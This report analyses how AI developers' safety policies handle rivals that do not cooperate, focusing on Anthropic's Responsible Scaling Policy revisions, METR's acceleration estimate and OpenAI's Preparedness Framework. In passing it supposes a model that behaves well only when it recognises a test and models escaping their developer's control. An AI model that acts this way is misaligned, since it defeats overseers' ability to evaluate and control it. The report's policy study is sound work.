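# Fallback commitments for AI developers when assumed coordination fails

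## What a fallback commitment is and why a developer's plan needs one

A fallback commitment is an AI developer's advance statement of what it will do if competitors or governments do not act as its safety plan assumes. The term applies to frontier developers, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that train AI models at or near the most capable level yet reached. There are only a handful of them because the work takes a great deal of computing power, energy, capital and specialist skill, as *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) notes.

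A safety plan is a developer's account of how it will control the dangers of its models. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and eleven other companies had followed by early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. Many of these plans rely on what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls if-then commitments. If a model reaches a capability threshold, a level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards, the developer puts those safeguards in place.

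A developer can keep such a promise by itself, but whether keeping it makes anyone safer depends partly on other companies, and the larger proposals depend on them entirely. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), set out three steps for slowing AI progress. Anthropic took one alone by agreeing to give outside evaluators access close to an employee's. The other two need the consent of rival companies, democratic governments and finally authoritarian ones. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, observed that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time, yet their proposals depend on mutual collaboration and, to an extent, on regulation. A fallback commitment covers the period, possibly long, when that consent is missing.

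### The collective action problem

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three worked at OpenAI, gave an early account of how caution takes money and time. A responsible developer tests its systems, pays for research into their effects, and must be willing to delay a release or abandon a project. It may lose the advantages of being first, including customers who find it hard to switch and early access to scarce hardware, data and staff. Customers cannot easily reward caution because they have little means of judging how safe a complex model is, and an accident may hurt people who never bought the product.

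Caution also provides only incomplete protection. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that one company's strong security helps little if its competitors release vulnerable systems that criminals can exploit. The danger therefore depends on what every developer does, while each developer bears the whole burden of its own caution. This is a collective action problem, in which all developers would be better off if all were cautious, but each has a reason to leave the caution to others.

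A small table with invented numbers shows the mechanism. Each number is how well one developer does, given its own choice and its rival's.

| | The rival is careful | The rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| The developer is careful | 3 | 0 |
| The developer goes fast | 4 | 1 |

If a developer's rival is careful, the developer scores 4 by going fast and 3 by being careful. If the rival goes fast, the scores are 1 and 0. Going fast is better in both cases, and the same is true for the rival, so both go fast and score 1 when they could have scored 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied the term to the AI industry in 2026, when more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework to slow development. The signatories acknowledged that no company could slow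 down alone under "intense competitive pressure".

Askell and colleagues name five conditions that make cooperation more likely, and four of them change numbers in this table. Larger shared gains from cooperation raise the 3. Smaller losses for a careful developer whose rival is not careful raise the 0, and smaller gains from exploiting a careful rival lower the 4. Larger shared losses from a race lower the 1. If the 4 fell below the 3, a developer would have no reason to exploit a careful rival, and if the 0 rose above the 1, a developer would do better by being careful even against a fast rival. The fifth condition is trust, meaning each side's estimate of what the other will do.

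The table may not closely match the real industry. Askell and colleagues concede that latecomers to a market often do better than pioneers, and they limit their analysis to cases where being first brings at least a moderate advantage. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that competition can also reward care, in what he calls a race to the top. He says recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice and tell the companies they turned down, which then adopt it. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a safety-minded company racing at the front induces others to race too, towards a safety standard he considers far too low. Amodei grants part of this, writing that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Recruits may well reward an easy, visible practice, but they seem less likely to reward a company for holding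 back its best model for half a year.

According to *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a conditional commitment is enough to overcome the prisoner's dilemma, but an unconditional one is not. In the table, if a developer promises to be careful whatever happens, its rival still earns more by going fast (4) than by being careful (3). If the developer instead promises to be careful only when its rival is, and the rival believes it, the rival earns 3 by being careful and 1 by going fast, because both would then race.

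Every conditional promise implies that the developer may act differently if the condition isn't met. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models an AI race in which one type of player behaves safely if its opponent also commits to safety and unsafely if it doesn't. When the opponent doesn't commit, the result is merely poor for the companies but may be the most dangerous one for the public. A fallback commitment is a developer's advance decision about what it will do in that situation other than race.

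Choosing a fallback commitment involves a trade-off. A developer that promises to stay careful even when its rival does not gives up the pressure on the rival that made its conditional promise work. Promising to race instead keeps that pressure, but it means accepting the full danger of a race whenever the pressure fails.

### How the assumption can fail

Most simply, a rival may not match the developer's safeguards, even if it acts in good faith. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that one actor's view of good risk assessment and mitigation may differ greatly from another's, so a rival can believe it is being careful and still fall short.

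Competitors may also never reach an agreement. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) lists the obstacles: they have to build trust, stay within antitrust law, make credible promises, and work across differing worldviews. Or they may reach an agreement that later breaks down. The 2021 game model includes a player that claims to commit to safety and then takes the unsafe action. The model's remedies are punishment by the other player or by an outside institution. AI companies had no such institution at the end of 2026. They had signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves, and Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

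Governments may decline to act or may oppose restraint. According to AINews's summary, Anthropic based its original policy on the expectation that governments would recognise the emerging risks and collaborate on safeguards too large for one company. By September 2026, President Trump was pushing back against a slowdown.

Finally, the developer may not know which of these situations it is in. It cannot see a rival's unreleased models or internal safeguards, and a rival that discloses nothing may be working carefully or taking no precautions. Anthropic acknowledges this problem with its own promises, writing that in many cases it "will not have enough information to determine that the relevant scenario applies". A commitment that depends on clear facts about rivals will therefore often fail.

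### Four actions and five parts

Suppose a developer has a two-month lead, meaning its nearest rival would need two months to reach the developer's current capability. The developer's next model is almost ready, but its staff cannot show that the model is safe. They suspect it behaves well only when it recognises a test, and they want five more months to find out. The company had planned to wait for proper safeguards on the understanding that its rivals would wait too, but the nearest rival has not announced whether it will.

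Proposals for such a moment usually contain one or more of four actions.

- The developer can pause, which here means a unilateral pause: it stops or delays training or deployment without any promise that others will do the same. In this case the rival would draw level three months before the safety work was complete.
- It can notify governments, giving officials the test results and its reasons for worry.
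- It can raise a public alarm and tell everyone.
- It can share its safety findings with the rival and with outside reviewers, so that the rival's model is less dangerous when it arrives.

The company can combine these actions, and only the pause directly uses up its lead. Without a fallback commitment, its managers would choose among the actions during the few weeks when commercial pressure is greatest and they know least about the rival.

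A commitment needs five parts to be useful at that point. The right-hand column shows how the invented developer might have filled them in.

| Part | What it settles | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which situation brings the commitment into force | The model has passed a capability threshold, its safety is unproven, and the rival has not agreed to wait |
| Evidence | What counts as proof of that situation | Agreed tests of the model; for the rival, published safeguards, with silence counted as a refusal |
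| Decision-maker | Who rules that the trigger has occurred | A committee of the board, after hearing an outside evaluator |
| Action | What the developer then does | Notify the government within a week, and hold the model back while the lead lasts |
| End condition | When the duty stops | The evaluator accepts the safety argument, or the rival releases a comparable model and the board publishes its reasons for going ahead |

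Developers' statements often lack some of these parts. Amodei writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely and adds, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That sentence has a trigger and an action, but Amodei does not say there what evidence would change the company's belief, who would make the finding, or what would allow work to resume.

Developers have a reason to avoid detail. Anthropic writes that, because AI is moving so quickly, it cannot yet specify which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a risk threshold. A company that names an exact test in advance may end up bound by a test that no longer measures anything. This is a good reason to leave the choice of test open, but a much weaker reason to leave the decision-maker unnamed, because a company can name a committee today whatever the tests turn out to be.

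Who decides matters because the developer has a stake in the answer. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive called for a slower pace. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”* (If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies), by campaigners for a global halt, goes further. It argues that a plan which fails when the head of a company refuses "is no plan at all", and that if one company shut down, another would take its place. This is a strong argument against treating developers' promises as a substitute for law, but it leaves open what a developer should do in the months or years before any law exists, which is the only period a fallback commitment addresses.

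### Absolute risk and marginal risk

Once its rival catches up, the hypothetical developer will hear a new argument for release, that the danger already exists and one more model adds little to it. This argument depends on distinguishing absolute risk, the danger that a developer's systems pose, from marginal risk, the danger they add to what other developers' systems already pose. Anthropic describes marginal risk analysis as an argument that its own risks are relatively lower "when keeping in mind the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems".

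A model's marginal risk can be much smaller than its absolute risk or almost as large, depending on the kind of danger. Suppose that either of two companies' models, if it were the only one available, would carry a 4 per cent chance of enabling a catastrophic attack within a year. Most people who would misuse one model would settle for the other, so releasing both might raise the chance only to 5 per cent. The second model's absolute risk is then 4 points and its marginal risk is 1. Suppose instead that each model has a 4 per cent chance of escaping its developer's control. If the two chances are independent, the chance of at least one escape is 1 − 0.96 × 0.96, or 7.84 per cent, so the second model's marginal risk is 3.84 points. A developer that argues from marginal risk therefore has to say which danger it means.

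Anthropic argues for looking beyond its own absolute risk because society cares about the total risk. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. But every developer can reason this way. With five similar models on sale, removing any one hardly changes the chance of an attack, so all five companies can truthfully report a small marginal risk while the absolute risk stays the same. Each developer also estimates its own marginal risk, and Williams and Freund warn that a company allowed to proceed whenever that risk is small has an incentive to argue that it is small "even when it wasn't".

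### Fallbacks that tighten, loosen or require speech

Some fallback commitments hold a developer to stricter conduct. In a competitor-contingent commitment, the developer starts from modest safeguards and promises stronger ones while stated facts about its rivals hold, for example that they have comparable safeguards or are too far behind to overtake it. The invented developer would be making this kind of commitment if it promised to hold its model back for as long as it had a clear lead.

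Other fallback commitments loosen safeguards. The developer starts with strict ones and keeps an escape clause that lets it lower them when a rival proceeds without them. Williams and Freund describe Anthropic's policy as having moved from this loosening design to the tightening one in February 2026.

In principle, both designs can lead a developer to keep strict safeguards when rivals are strict and weaker ones when they are not. The results differ when the developer cannot tell what its rivals are doing. If it requires strong evidence before changing its safeguards, it will stay at the level where it started, which is lower in the tightening design and higher in the loosening design. Since developers normally have poor information about rivals, the starting point may matter more than the list of exceptions. However, outsiders may overlook the escape clause in the loosening design. Williams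 and Freund report that many people had taken Anthropic's earlier promise to pause as binding, and that some lost trust in the company's commitments when it dropped the promise.

A fallback can also require the developer only to tell officials, the public or other companies what it has found and why it is going ahead. The developer can do this without knowing what its rivals are doing and while giving up little of its lead, so it has fewer excuses for not doing it. Disclosure also gives outsiders information they lack, since, as *Safety cases for frontier AI* observes, developers have more and earlier information about their systems than anyone else. Its effect depends on how the people who receive it respond. Williams and Freund expect that if a company reports an unacceptable risk and releases the model anyway, the report will not provoke the reaction that a pause would.

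## Anthropic's policy: from an unconditional pause to commitments that depend on rivals

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has contained each of these designs. According to Williams and Freund, it was strict by default with an escape clause until February 2026. Since then, Anthropic has promised delays only while certain facts about its rivals hold. Otherwise, it mainly has to explain itself to the public. In November 2026, the company told investors that it had reached the capability threshold on which its promises to delay depend, so the exact wording of those promises began to matter.

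### The promise of 2023 and how Anthropic revised it

Under the original policy, as Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes it, Anthropic would test its models for dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves outside the company's control or helping a novice make a biological weapon. It would not release a model that proved too risky until adequate safeguards were ready. Anthropic graded the safeguards by AI Safety Level (ASL), with ASL-2 for the models of 2023 and ASL-3 for the next level of risk.

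Anthropic kept the promise when it rewrote the policy as version 2.0 in October 2024, but it changed how it would decide whether the promise applied. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), staff no longer had to run tests fixed in advance and instead had to argue that a model was far enough from each capability threshold. The company also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) lists the lapses that staff found in a review of the policy's first year. Staff had finished one round of tests three days late, left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and failed to design one set of tests to show the required safety margin. These lapses were small, and a rushed test is of little use, but the company did relax the three-month interval after missing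 it.

A larger gap appeared in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, the first model to trigger ASL-3 protections. In 2023 Anthropic had promised that by the time it reached ASL-3 it would define ASL-4, including the tests that would warn of ASL-4 danger. Obsolete reported that the policy in force in May 2025 had broad thresholds for the next level but no detailed warning tests. A company spokesperson called the 2023 text "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. Anthropic did not flag the promise's removal in its main version history, but discussed it in a marked-up comparison linked from the same page.

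By early 2026 another requirement was close to taking effect. Version 2.0 had added a threshold for models that could speed up AI research itself, and in March 2025 Anthropic split it into two levels. The lower level was the ability to automate entry-level research work. Once a model crossed it, the company had to make a case that it had found and reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before replacing the whole policy, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower level. The company admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and rested on more subjective judgements than it would like, so it published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway.

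### What version 3 changed

In the introduction to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem in which, if one developer pauses alone, the least careful may set the pace. Anthropic says "this situation has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. It describes its previous policy as a promise to bring its own risks down to acceptable levels "without regard to" what other developers did. This is in tension with Williams and Freund's account of the old policy's escape clause, under which rivals' conduct did matter.

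The new policy has two columns of safeguards for each capability threshold. The first lists safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt whatever its rivals do, and the second lists those it thinks every frontier developer should adopt. Anthropic writes of the second set that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The columns differ most at the automated R&D threshold, the point at which AI can replace Anthropic's researchers or, in the company's judgement, is doubling the pace of AI progress. There, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument for three things:

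- Nobody, including a team backed by a leading state, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing it.
- Insiders with the highest access, up to the chief executive, cannot use it for catastrophic harm either.
- The model has not acquired dangerous goals in training, or is otherwise unlikely to cause catastrophe by itself.

At the same threshold, Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security research projects, log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats, and assess its models' behaviour systematically. It also plans to build an internal team or method that finds ways around its safeguards better than outside volunteers do, and to publish its findings for external review. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April 2026, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it completed the internal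 testing goal on 6 October, almost three months early. But the company could finish every item and still be unable to make the strong argument it recommends to the industry, and its own plan does not oblige it to wait until it can.

Anthropic gives a second reason for the rewrite, unrelated to rivals. It found lists of specific controls for future models "overly rigid" and preferred to describe the argument a developer should be able to make. A list written in 2023 could easily require the wrong protections for a model in 2027. But an outsider can check whether a developer has followed a list, whereas someone has to judge whether an argument is good enough. For most decisions, the policy gives that role to Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer.

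In exchange, the policy requires more disclosure. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report describing its models' risks and its reasons for going ahead. Version 3.2, in April 2026, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to keep the company to its public purpose, request outside reviews of these reports and approve the reviewers. The Trust would elect a majority of the board under the share structure described in Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

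### Appendix A, row by row

Appendix A lists the commitments that depend on rivals in a three-row table, with each row pairing a scenario with a commitment. This section uses the wording of version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026. Two of the rows apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as models it has concluded cross the automated R&D threshold, so neither row can require anything until Anthropic reaches that conclusion.

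*Anthropic in the lead* applies when the company has developed, or will imminently develop, a highly capable model and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic must then have a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, along the lines of its industry-wide recommendations. It will delay development and deployment as needed, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic needs clear evidence about its rivals before this duty begins, but the duty ends once it no longer believes it has a significant lead, so uncertainty about rivals favours going ahead in both cases. The policy does not define a significant lead.

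*Competitors have strong safety measures* applies when Anthropic has "strong evidence" that every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model can make strong arguments that it has contained catastrophic risk. Anthropic will then match or exceed their overall protection, as far as it can determine it, and will delay until it can. This promise is demanding because the rivals' standard would be high, but it doesn't apply if even one close competitor has poor safeguards or reveals too little for anyone to judge them.

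The *general upleveling* commitment has no capability threshold. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better protection, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make "a significant effort" to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything. Because Anthropic is excused when matching a protection would cost it more, the commitment adds little pressure where safety is expensive.

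Anthropic hopes these promises will help the industry avoid an inadvertent "race to the bottom", to the extent that other developers put safety first and can show that they do. This fits the logic of conditional commitments, since a careful rival can secure careful behaviour from Anthropic, provided every other close rival is careful too. The bargain is usable with two leading companies, but with five, any one careless rival can undo it.

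### When a close rival has weak safeguards

The table below shows the duty to delay in each situation. It has no row for the case where the fallback question is most pressing, when a rival is close and careless.

| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | Duty to delay a highly capable model |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have one | Yes, until it has a strong safety argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
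| Strong evidence that every close rival can show its models are safe | Yes, until it matches them |
| A close rival has weak safeguards | None |
| It cannot tell | None stated; Anthropic uses its best judgement |

Under Anthropic's policy, the hypothetical developer with a two-month lead and five months of safety work to do would have to wait only if two months counts as a significant lead. Even then, it could release the model after two months, with three months of work unfinished. The duty to match careful competitors would not apply, because the rival's silence is not strong evidence that it is being careful.

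Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in cases that the table omits. It added this point in version 3.1, after readers noted that the language could be clearer, and explained that it had always been free to pause. Employees and critics now know that Anthropic may still pause alone, so a future manager would have a weaker case for claiming that the policy forbids it. But the statement is not specific enough for anyone to say later that Anthropic should have paused and didn't.

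The firmer duties concern explanation and approval. Suppose Anthropic determines that AI systems like its own impose a high absolute risk across the industry, and it justifies going ahead partly by its small marginal risk. Its Risk Report must then cover four further matters:

- what it knows about how its capabilities and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors;
- how that comparison affected its assessment of risk;
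- the benefits, if any, of keeping its models available or pushing capabilities further;
- what it did to raise public awareness of the danger and to encourage regulation.

The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report if the marginal-risk argument plays a "major role" in the decision. Ordinary reports need approval only from the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who tell the board and the Trust afterwards.

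This procedure is useful. A developer that must publicly describe its rivals' safeguards has a reason to find out what they are, and a developer that must list its lobbying for regulation cannot easily claim concern while doing nothing. The procedure also stops two executives from using the argument on their own. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, the responsible scaling officer is Sam McCandlish, a co-founder like Amodei, so both of the usual approvers are founders.

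The procedure has two weak points, and Anthropic controls both. The procedure begins only when Anthropic itself finds the industry-wide risk high, and the policy doesn't name anyone to decide whether the marginal-risk argument played a major role. Approval is also tied to the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes on its own schedule rather than with each release, so a model may already be in use when the board and the Trust consider the argument for it.

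It is also unclear how independent the Trust is. Observer reports that Amodei and his six co-founders would control 50.1 per cent of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the company's prospectus that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust. He regards it as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Requiring the Trust's approval would still create a record and a second group of people who could refuse.

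### The automated R&D threshold and its three wordings

Anthropic's promises depend heavily on whether a model is highly capable, so the definition of the automated R&D threshold matters as much as the promises. Anthropic has worded that definition three ways in 2026.

In version 3.0, a model would cross the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers could take that to mean doubling either the pace of progress or researchers' productivity. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) settled on the pace of progress, which is harder to double because researchers who do twice as much work do not necessarily make twice as much progress. In the company's hypothetical example, developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their methods in a year, a ninefold effective increase. Doubling the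 pace would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

Version 3.1 also set two ways to cross the threshold. The first was for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second was for Anthropic to see or expect progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, provided that automation was plausibly a substantial cause and that the trend could lead to still greater acceleration.

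Anthropic tightened the second route in version 3.4, in July. Progress must now also be double the fastest sustained rate that Anthropic has seen without significant AI help, over at least three generations of models, and further acceleration must seem likely, not just possible. Anthropic explains that AI could be speeding up research while other sources of progress dried up, leaving the overall pace unchanged. It didn't want to count that as crossing the threshold, because it aimed to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with less and less human involvement.

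The reasoning is sound if runaway acceleration is the only worry. It is less convincing if the threshold is also meant to test whether people still control the research, since AI could do most of the work at a company making steady progress. Each change also made the threshold harder to cross, which briefly delayed the point at which the duties in Appendix A could begin.

### METR's estimate of the acceleration

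The outside evidence on that threshold comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models. NDTV reports that it is funded by donations and accepts no payment, although AI companies give it access to their models. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the section on automated R&D in Anthropic's February Risk Report, and it expected the company to update the public version. Its researchers worked with the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and published two documents on 5 November.

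METR estimated how much faster Anthropic now improves its models. It used the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, into one score. METR found that the score has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. thezvi quotes this result in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Infobae explains that the figure is higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model because METR included newer models that the company had not released.

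METR also based its overall judgement on about 15 staff interviews, internal surveys and data on computing power. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though a true multiple near 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, with great uncertainty. Most of that contribution came from AI assisting human researchers, though METR saw signs that models working alone would soon contribute more.

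The estimate is uncertain. The index rewards tasks whose results are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. The most striking number in the coverage, a twelvefold productivity gain that staff reported for the company's best internal model, came from informal Slack polls, which METR considered very weak evidence. Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential material, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would show others how to go faster. His concern is reasonable, but the removals leave readers relying on METR's judgement for the central finding.

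The figure of 1.9 also doesn't measure the threshold directly, because METR compared present progress with past progress, whereas Anthropic's policy requires a comparison with what progress would be now without significant help from AI. Suppose the earlier rate was 1 and the present rate is 1.9. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the 0.9 increase, or 0.72, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.18 without it, and 1.9 is only 1.6 times that. On the same assumption, the present rate would have to reach about 2.7 for AI to have doubled the pace, which is within METR's range but well above its best estimate. The 80 per cent is uncertain, so this calculation can't show whether the threshold has been met, but it suggests how people who have seen the same data can reach different answers.

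Anthropic and METR reached different answers. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic judged that acceleration was below a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that the threshold had already been crossed. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, adds that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of Anthropic's report, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by then. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who compared the later assessment with Anthropic's policy, thought that the company had crossed it.

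### November 2026: the threshold met, and no row that clearly applies

Anthropic disclosed its own conclusion in the prospectus for its public share offering. Zinner compares three versions. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that it had previously failed to notice one until afterwards, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had determined that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models". It also deleted a line saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

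The system card that Anthropic published with its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is dated 9 November. In it, the company writes that it does not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". As Zinner points out, the filing and the card can both be true. The policy allows the company to make a determination based on what it observes or expects, and the filing concerns expected progress while the card concerns one model. Acting on expectations is sensible because by the time an acceleration shows up in benchmark scores, the research behind it is already over.

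The duties to delay in Appendix A depend on a highly capable model, and Anthropic says Mythos 5.2 is not one. The company can say that its pace of progress has met the threshold without having concluded that any particular model has. For *Anthropic in the lead* to apply, it would also have to say that a highly capable model was imminent. The filing does not identify which future models the company has in mind or when it expects them.

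Even if one is imminent, the company would need clear evidence that no competitor will soon have its own. The public evidence suggests otherwise. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes OpenAI as saying it is "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher by March 2028, and Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Amodei describes the leading American companies as often only a few months apart. The row *Competitors have strong safety measures* would require strong evidence that every close rival can show it has contained the risk, and there is little public sign of that after the year's hacking incidents involving AI agents. So *General upleveling* is the only row that could plainly apply in November 2026, and it does not require a delay.

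Anthropic has not publicly said which row applies. In its filing of 10 November, it wrote that it was "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold and would report further. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. On 5 November, McCandlish had promised a report on where the company stood against the policy. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic was considering changes to the policy to keep humans in control of developing frontier models, and that it did not expect to be able to let Claude safely design new generations without meaningful human oversight.

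The determination does have consequences outside Appendix A. Anthropic's own list of work at the threshold now applies, and an outside reviewer must examine any Risk Report that covers a highly capable model and omits important information from its public version. The last report appeared in August, so the next is due by February 2027. At the end of November, Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January. He presented the delay as the company's choice and did not cite any row of the appendix.

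Anthropic has meanwhile given investors a more cautious account of what it would do alone. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the company will not slow down by itself, apart from admitting outside evaluators, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI. Playtech.ro's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, citing Gizmodo, reports that the founders warned in their letter to investors that safety might require a slower pace of progress. Both statements are consistent with Appendix A. The company is prepared to slow down, but the conditions under which it has committed to do so are unlikely to occur.

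### Did version 3 break a promise?

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, and his colleague Holden Karnofsky defended the new policy. Mowshowitz and commenters on LessWrong, an online forum that often discusses AI risk, argued that the company had broken its word. Williams and Freund took a middle position, pointing to both the old escape clause and the trust the company lost.

Anthropic can fairly say that it changed the policy openly, before any rival had put it in the position it feared. It had called the policy a living document from the start, and its board must approve each change after consulting the Trust. A promise that a company can amend through a published procedure is weaker than a contract, as anyone who read the procedure would have known. Anthropic could also argue that keeping an unsustainable promise until it failed would have been worse.

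However, the collective action problem behind the change was already known when Anthropic made its promise. Askell and colleagues had set it out four years earlier, in 2019. What had changed by 2026 was the expectation that governments would join in. But if the old policy already had an escape clause for a reckless rival, as Williams and Freund hold, that clause covered the situation Anthropic gave as its reason. Anthropic could have kept the strict default and used the clause if it could show that the situation had arisen. Under the new policy, somebody must instead show that rivals are far behind or demonstrably safe before Anthropic has to wait.

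The timing also gives critics a limited argument. Anthropic gave up the stricter design two weeks after admitting that it could barely rule out the next research threshold. It was already writing the risk reports that this threshold would have required, so the admission does not prove that it wanted to escape the requirements. But when Anthropic earlier dropped its promise to define ASL-4, Obsolete asked what a commitment means if a company can walk it back without public scrutiny. Anthropic made the 2026 change despite plenty of scrutiny.

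Amodei has said that Anthropic "would stop" if it no longer believed that AI could be built safely. He attached no condition about rivals, so on its face this is a broader promise than anything in Appendix A. It is also much harder to trigger than the 2023 promise, which required a halt if a single model had inadequate safeguards, even if Anthropic was sure it could fix the problem in six months. Amodei's remark would apply only if the company's leaders concluded that safe development was impossible, and they could miss every safety target for years without reaching that conclusion.

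## What other developers' documents say happens if rivals do not follow

Amodei's "we would stop" resembles a promise that Anthropic and fifteen other companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each company agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below them. The promise had no exception for cases where rivals went ahead, but each company chose its own thresholds and judged its own compliance. Several signatories have since written policies that make their conduct depend on what their rivals do.

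### OpenAI's adjustment clause

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two capability thresholds. A model at the High threshold significantly increases the risk from existing routes to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" this risk before it releases such a model. A model at the Critical threshold opens an unprecedented route to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have safeguards during development as well. As of April 2025, it had not worked out what those should be, so its rule is to "halt further development" until it has.

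The framework also contains an escape clause. If another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in that area, on four conditions:

- It can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened.
- It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
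- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to prove it.

OpenAI's reason is that a careless rival raises the danger for everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), mentions only a rival that "releases" a high-risk system, but the framework itself also covers a rival that only develops one. This broader wording is harder to justify for misuse, because criminals cannot easily use an unreleased model and OpenAI can hardly inspect it.

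Suppose a rival releases a model that can guide a novice through making a known biological weapon, and users easily get around its refusals. OpenAI has an equally capable model that refuses more reliably. OpenAI also monitors accounts for misuse and lets only vetted laboratories use the model for the riskiest topics, but its managers want to drop the vetting.

OpenAI would first confirm the facts. Biologists could buy access to the rival's model and test its refusals within weeks, which would give OpenAI good evidence about that safeguard. OpenAI would have little evidence about whether the rival's staff catch and ban dangerous users, because the biologists could not see that.

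Suppose the rival's model alone carries a 4 per cent chance of enabling a catastrophic attack within a year. OpenAI might estimate that its own model would raise the overall risk to 4.1 per cent with vetting and 4.3 per cent without it. The increases would be small because most people who would misuse OpenAI's model already have an easier tool. The framework gives no figure for a meaningful increase, so OpenAI would have to decide whether the extra 0.2 percentage points from skipping vetting, or one more chance in 500, is meaningful.

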